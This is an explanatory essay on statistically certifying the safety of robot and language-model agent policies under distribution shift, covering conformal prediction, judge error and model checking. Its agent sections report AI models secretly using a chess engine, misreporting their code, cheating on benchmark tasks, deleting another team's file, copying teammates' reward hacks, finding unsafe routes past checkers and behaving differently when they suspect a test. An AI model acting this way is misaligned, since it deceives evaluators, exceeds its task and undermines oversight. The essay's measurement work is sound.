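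Most shifts of the same size do less harm. If the average wind speed rises by 0.45 standard deviations and wind speeds follow a bell curve, the distance is 0.1. A policy that failed in the windiest 1% of runs before the shift would then fail in about 3%.

The calculation can also run backwards, from the failure rate we want in use to the one we have to certify in testing.

| Kullback-Leibler distance | What a 1% failure rate in testing can become | Test failure rate that guarantees 1% in use | Successes in a row needed, at 99% confidence |
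|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.16% | 2,900 |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 0.0025% | 184,000 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.000017% | 27 million |

A simulator might produce 27 million runs, but the guarantee would also have to allow for differences between the simulator and the real system. A physical robot cannot produce enough runs to protect against a general shift of 0.1 at a failure rate of 1%.

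### Reweighting when only the inputs change

A tester who knows what has changed can give a much stronger guarantee than the worst-case one. Under covariate shift, the inputs have a new distribution but the policy's chance of failure for any given input stays the same. For a delivery robot, the inputs might be the state of the floor and the weight of the parcel. The tester weights each test run, as in importance sampling, by the probability of its input in use divided by the probability of that input in testing.

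Suppose 900 of 1,000 test runs were on dry floors and 100 on wet ones, with failure rates of 0.5% and 5%. The overall failure rate in testing is 0.95%. In use, half the runs are on wet floors, so each dry test run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each wet one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted failure rate is 2.75%. This shift has a Kullback-Leibler distance of 0.51, and the worst-case limit on the failure rate for any shift of that size is 22%.

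Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 wet runs together now count for as much as the 900 dry ones. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. Here it is 360, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 360 ordinary runs. If only 10 of the 1,000 test runs had been on wet floors, it would be 40. With no wet runs, there is nothing to reweight, and the method can't give any guarantee for wet floors.

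In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined such weights with conformal prediction. Their program learns a temporal-logic formula that separates good recordings from bad ones. A good recording might show a robot arm putting a block in a basket without crossing a marked boundary. The program then gives each new recording a set of plausible labels. To find the threshold, it moves up the sorted scores until it has covered a share 1 − η of the total weight, rather than that share of the runs.

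The guarantee requires exact weights, which are rarely available for whole recordings. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing each recording's distance to its neighbours in the training data with its distance to its neighbours in a small set of deployment recordings, and they cap extreme values. Their printed formula also omits the new recording's weight. With equal weights, this would mean using K instead of K + 1 in step 3, which is a small error in a large sample. The omission matters more if the new recording has a large weight.

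In Wang and colleagues' experiments, weighted and ordinary conformal prediction gave almost the same results. They suggest that little shift was left to correct because they had already adjusted the formula with the deployment recordings. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how well the weights work when the shift is large.

### A shield for a learned flight controller

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal prediction to change a policy's actions instead of only monitoring them. The policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the rule requires the airspeed to stay within a band around the commanded speed at the end of a one-minute run. A "shield" predicts the airspeed over the next six steps (0.6 seconds), allowing for error, and overrides the throttle if the worst case would break the rule. The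 paper compares this shield with a simple one that only limits how fast the throttle can change.

They calibrated the conformal shield in undisturbed conditions, then added noise, delays and a different aerodynamic model. Each percentage comes from 20 runs.

| Conditions | Allowed deviation | No shield | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 5% in the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
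| Mild disturbance | 4% in the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbance | 3% in the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbance | 2% in the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest test, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, the simple shield in 15 and the unprotected policy in 12. The conformal shield's lead over the unprotected policy is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the simple shield could well be chance. The exact 95% interval for its success rate goes from 75% to 99.9%. The rule's band also tightened as the disturbances grew, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the tighter band from that of the shift.

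The method doesn't provide a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as one. They don't state the number of calibration runs or the size of the shift. The allowance covers the error at a single step with 70% probability, and only in undisturbed conditions. If the errors were independent, all six predicted steps would stay within their allowances only 12% of the time. The 95% is a useful test result for these disturbances, but it doesn't apply to others.

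### Who sets the limit on the shift?

All the corrected guarantees assume that the shift is at most d, and data from before deployment can't establish that. This year's test runs of an office robot would be the same whether or not the floor is newly waxed next year, just as the data were the same for the sealed and leaky warehouses. The shift may also be a reaction to the policy, as when drivers learn to cut in front of a cautious car or a language-model agent detects that it is being tested.

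Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues treat this size as a setting the engineer adjusts to make the monitor more or less cautious. Cauchois and colleagues call an estimate of the expected future shift essential to their method and develop estimators for it, but any such estimate has to assume that future changes will resemble variation already in the data.

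Sometimes the engineer does know enough to bound the shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier paper by Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, simulates a robot arm that picks up a box from a random position in a 20-centimetre square. The shift moves the square by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new squares overlap by 90.25%, so the distribution of starting positions has shifted by 0.0975 in total variation. If nothing else changes, the distribution of runs can't have shifted by more than that. The paper's estimates from data, 0.051 and 0.076 for different versions of the monitor, are below this limit, but they are not strictly comparable with it because they exclude runs in which the arm failed to place the box.

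Without such knowledge, the tester can estimate the shift from early runs in deployment, but this may take more data than it saves. For the drones, Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing 800 recordings from the original conditions with 500 from the changed ones. A tester with those 500 could calibrate the monitor on them directly and would need no limit on the shift. Their estimate also has no confidence level of its own, and they drew the runs for testing coverage from the same 500 recordings, so the test was not independent. They do say that they estimated the shift only to validate the method.

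Rahaman and colleagues reduce the need for new data by measuring a condition that accompanies the shift, such as traffic density. In their simulation, a car must avoid two moving obstacles, and the condition is the obstacles' average sideways speed. They trained a generative model on five of ten environments to produce prediction errors typical of a given speed. During a run, the controller measures the speed, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors and derives its safety margins from them, adding an allowance for the model's inaccuracy.

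The target was 90% coverage. With margins from a single fixed environment, a car that planned its whole route at the start collided frequently. Using artificial errors without the extra allowance also led to some collisions. With the allowance, coverage reached the target in all ten environments and collisions almost disappeared. The method assumes that the measured condition captures everything that matters about the shift. For a new condition, it estimates the allowance from the nearest known ones. The calculation took up to half a second per step, while the simulated car moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

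Monitoring after deployment requires no limit on the shift, but it detects a problem only after the shift has begun to have effects. Suppose that, as in the sequential tests described earlier, a tester bets against the claim that the failure rate is still at most 1%. If the rate has risen to 8%, even the best possible bets take about 47 runs on average to reject the claim at 99% confidence, and about four of those runs fail. Robustness scores can give an earlier warning, because runs may start to pass by smaller margins before any of them fail. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction, which widen the allowance after each mistake, keep the error rate near its target only on average over time, so errors can be frequent during a difficult period if they are rarer later.

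The remaining option is to certify the policy again under the new conditions. This requires no assumption about the size of the shift, but each certificate that the failure rate is at most 1% needs 459 new runs without a failure, or more if the tester divides δ among the certificates. A delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day needs 23 days to collect that many runs. If the floor, the furniture or the number of people in the corridors changes more often than that, the new certificate will be out of date before it is complete.

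## Language-model agents: what the sampled runs represent

A language-model agent, which works by writing text and calling software tools, gets a different task from almost every user, whereas a delivery robot repeats much the same trip every day. Suppose an office uses such an agent to tidy its file server and tells it never to delete files before a backup is confirmed. The tester can easily collect runs by restoring the server from a saved copy each time. It is harder to tell whether a run broke the rule and which future tasks the runs represent.

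### From an action log to a run

The policy here is the language model together with its instructions, its tools and the settings that control how it draws each word. A state consists of all the text so far and the contents of the server. The agent's log lists its tool calls and their results in order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats such a log as a finite sequence of actions and uses a version of temporal logic for finite sequences. Once the agent has finished its task, the log covers the whole run, so each rule is either satisfied or violated.

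The formula ¬delete U confirmed is too strict for the backup rule, because it fails an agent that deletes nothing and never asks for a backup. The tester can use

(¬delete U confirmed) ∨ □¬delete,

where ∨ means "or". The formula has to hold for each file separately, since a backup of one folder shouldn't allow the agent to delete another.

For tasks that end, the earlier run counts apply, including the 459 runs without a violation that certify a violation rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence. If an assistant never stops working, its sampled runs need a time limit. The monitor of Daca and colleagues doesn't work here because it relies on runs returning to earlier states, and a run whose text keeps growing never does.

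Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Existing runtime checks cover single steps or short horizons. In one study, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Although this is only one study, it is a good reason to judge whole runs and to include task completion in the property.

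### Deciding whether a run broke the rule

A program can find a delete command in a log, but it might miss cases where the agent overwrites a file or writes a script that deletes it later. It is also unclear whether a backup counts as "confirmed" only after the agent has checked the copy or as soon as the agent has written that the copy exists.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much can depend on such definitions. OpenAI's Astra model was told that a test would measure "your ability to play chess", and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required Astra to rely on its own thinking, and it used the engine in none of 5 runs. The difference is far too large to be chance. But the definition changed Astra's instructions, so the second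 result doesn't settle whether the first 20 runs broke a rule.

Many testers use another language model as the judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and labels both single actions and whole runs. Its American counterpart, CAISI, built a similar tool to search its logs for cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human and model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds tasks with loopholes whose use a program can detect. This method detects only violations the designer planned for.

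People can also overrule an automatic grader when it is right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first taking them for grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported which numbers its code used.

### How judge error biases the estimate

Let v be the true share of runs that break the rule, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of innocent runs that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged runs is then

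r = s·v + f·(1 − v).

Suppose 1% of runs violate the property (v), and the judge flags 80% of violating runs (s) and 2% of the others (f). The judge then flags 2.78% of all runs, and about 71% of those flags are false alarms. With more runs, the estimate gets closer to 2.78% rather than to the true violation rate of 1%.

A tester who knows s and f can calculate the true rate from v = (r − f)/(s − f). But this correction is very sensitive to f when violations are rare. If f is 2% and the tester believes it is 1%, the formula gives 2.25%, more than twice the true rate.

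Having a person read every flagged log is safer and, in this example, requires reading about 28 logs per 1,000 runs. If the person judges them correctly, the only remaining errors are missed violations, so r = s·v. After 459 runs without a confirmed violation, the zero-failure rule limits r to 1%, which limits v to 1%/0.8 = 1.25%. To limit v itself to 1%, the tester needs 574 runs.

The tester usually has to estimate s as well. AISI tested its judge on cheating examples that people had found by hand, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cases. If a judge catches 40 of 50 such examples, the exact 95% interval for s runs from 66% to 90%. With s = 66%, the limit on v rises to 1.5%, and the certificate's error probability rises from 1% to 3.5% because the estimate of s can be wrong too. Examples found by hand are probably easier to spot than the rest,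 which would make the true s lower.

### Unrolling the token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb use these probabilities to build a Markov chain in which each state is a text written so far, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026). They had already applied model checking to language models in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025).

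1. Start from one input and calculate the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
2. Create a new state for each token with a probability of at least 0.5%. Assign the remaining probability to a "pruned" state.
3. Continue from each new state. Prune any path whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and cut off every path after 20 tokens.
4. Use the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability a that a finished text on one of the remaining paths satisfies the property.

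If b is the total probability of the pruned and cut-off paths, the true probability lies between a and a + b. It is a if all these paths violate the property and a + b if they all satisfy it. The interval involves no δ because nothing was sampled.

Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. A valid plan starts with one shaping operation, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing operations. They built a separate chain for each test part and counted the parts for which the lower limit on the probability of a correctly ordered plan was at least 90%.

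| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Average probability of a complete plan, lower limit | Average probability pruned | Parts certified at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

Test accuracy covers only the plan produced by always choosing the most probable token. The other columns cover everything the model might write when it draws tokens at random, as many agents do. With 1% of the data, for example, the most probable wrongly ordered plan for one part began with a finishing operation and had a probability of 0.35%. A tester would need to sample about 286 plans on average to see it.

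Spieker and colleagues' method needs a model trained on at least 30% of the data to certify that the ordering rule holds across the population of parts. They conclude that 30% is the smallest share at which the rule holds, but the model trained on 10% may also satisfy it for every part. From 10% upwards, none of the paths left after pruning broke the rule, so the certified proportion rises only because less probability is pruned.

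### Cost and access compared with sampling

Unrolling takes very little computation when the model almost always writes the same thing. With 70% of the data, the chain for a part had 18 states on average, so building it took about as much computation as writing one plan. The chain gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrongly ordered plan, and this bound averaged 2.6%. To certify a 2.6% bound for a single part by sampling, at 99% confidence, a tester would need to sample 175 plans and find them all correct.

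The advantage disappears when the model has many plausible continuations. Spieker and colleagues also tested an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as text strings. For each prompt, the chain had 13,150 states on average and took 485 seconds to build and 43 seconds to check. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one chemically valid molecule, the lower limit on the probability of a valid molecule averaged 8.4%. Complete strings, valid or not, accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average. Most of the remaining probability was pruned, so the upper limit could be as high as 84%.

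By the Okamoto bound, 738 sampled strings would be enough to estimate the probability of a valid molecule to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. At 20 tokens per string, sampling them would take about 14,800 model evaluations, roughly the number of states in the chain.

For an agent, the method fails at these settings. If the most probable token at every step has a probability of 99%, even the most probable path has a probability below 0.0001 after 917 tokens. By then the program has pruned every path, and the interval runs from 0 to 1. An agent's log can easily be longer than that, and it also contains replies from tools, for which the model provides no probabilities. Spieker and colleagues say they have not yet tried long texts.

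Unrolling also requires the model's token probabilities, which an outside tester may not be able to get. Sampling requires only the log, but it can be slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a simulation in which a language model controls one of the agents. Twenty runs of 60 steps took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 459 runs would take about 57 hours.

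### Scenarios and runs

Spieker and colleagues treat each part, not each plan, as the unit of evidence when they report the share of parts that meet the requirement. They make no such claim for molecules because their 200 prompts were not a random sample from any population. For an agent, the corresponding unit is the scenario, meaning a task together with its files, tools and instructions.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios and averages the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant is repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team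 was still using.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes some of these figures as shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of a scenario.

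The same cheating rate can result from very different behaviour. Suppose an agent is run five times in each of 25 scenarios and cheats in 5 of the 125 runs (4%). If it has the same small chance of cheating in every scenario, the runs are independent, and the exact 95% interval for the rate is 1.3% to 9.1%. If it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, the repeats add no information, so the evidence is one failure in 25 and the interval is 0.1% to 20.4%.

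If an agent never cheats in 25 randomly drawn scenarios, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%, of all scenarios could make it cheat. Repeating each scenario a million times would not lower this limit. The 459 successes needed for a limit of 1% at 99% confidence must therefore come from 459 different scenarios, and one run in each is enough. A tester with a fixed number of runs should use them on new scenarios, unless scenarios take much more work to create than to repeat.

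Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real tasks, so even the 11% limit wouldn't apply to an office's file server. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks. The large differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but small ones could easily be, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Runs can also depend on one another if agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, although they rarely cheated when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester should therefore count such a network as one run rather than 256.

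### An agent that suspects a test

An agent's actions depend on everything it reads, including signs that the task is artificial, such as an invented company or a password left in plain view. If these signs appear in nearly every test and hardly ever in real work, the tests estimate only how the agent behaves when the signs are present. Correcting for a bounded shift or reweighting the runs does not help then, because the distributions of text in tests and in real work barely overlap.

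凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

An agent may identify a task as a likely test and still behave as usual, so any effect on its behaviour has to be measured separately. peralice added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one artificial task. If they hold, a thousand runs of Fable 5.2 with that line would give a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 8.8% for its cheating rate, far below the 34% without the line.

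The bias can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A tester therefore can't assume that a test result is an upper or lower bound on how safely an agent behaves in real use.

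cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit runs, the model's internal activity linked the suspicion of a test to a concrete choice, but the report gives little indication of how those choices changed. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't correct the measured failure rates.

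The tester can avoid the problem by drawing logs at random from real work. As long as conditions stay the same, the agent suspects it is being tested equally often in the sample and in the rest of its work. If the logs are independent and the judge is reliable, the zero-failure rule then applies to actual use. But the agent has to be deployed before anyone can certify it, and by the time a violation appears in the logs, someone has already lost their files.
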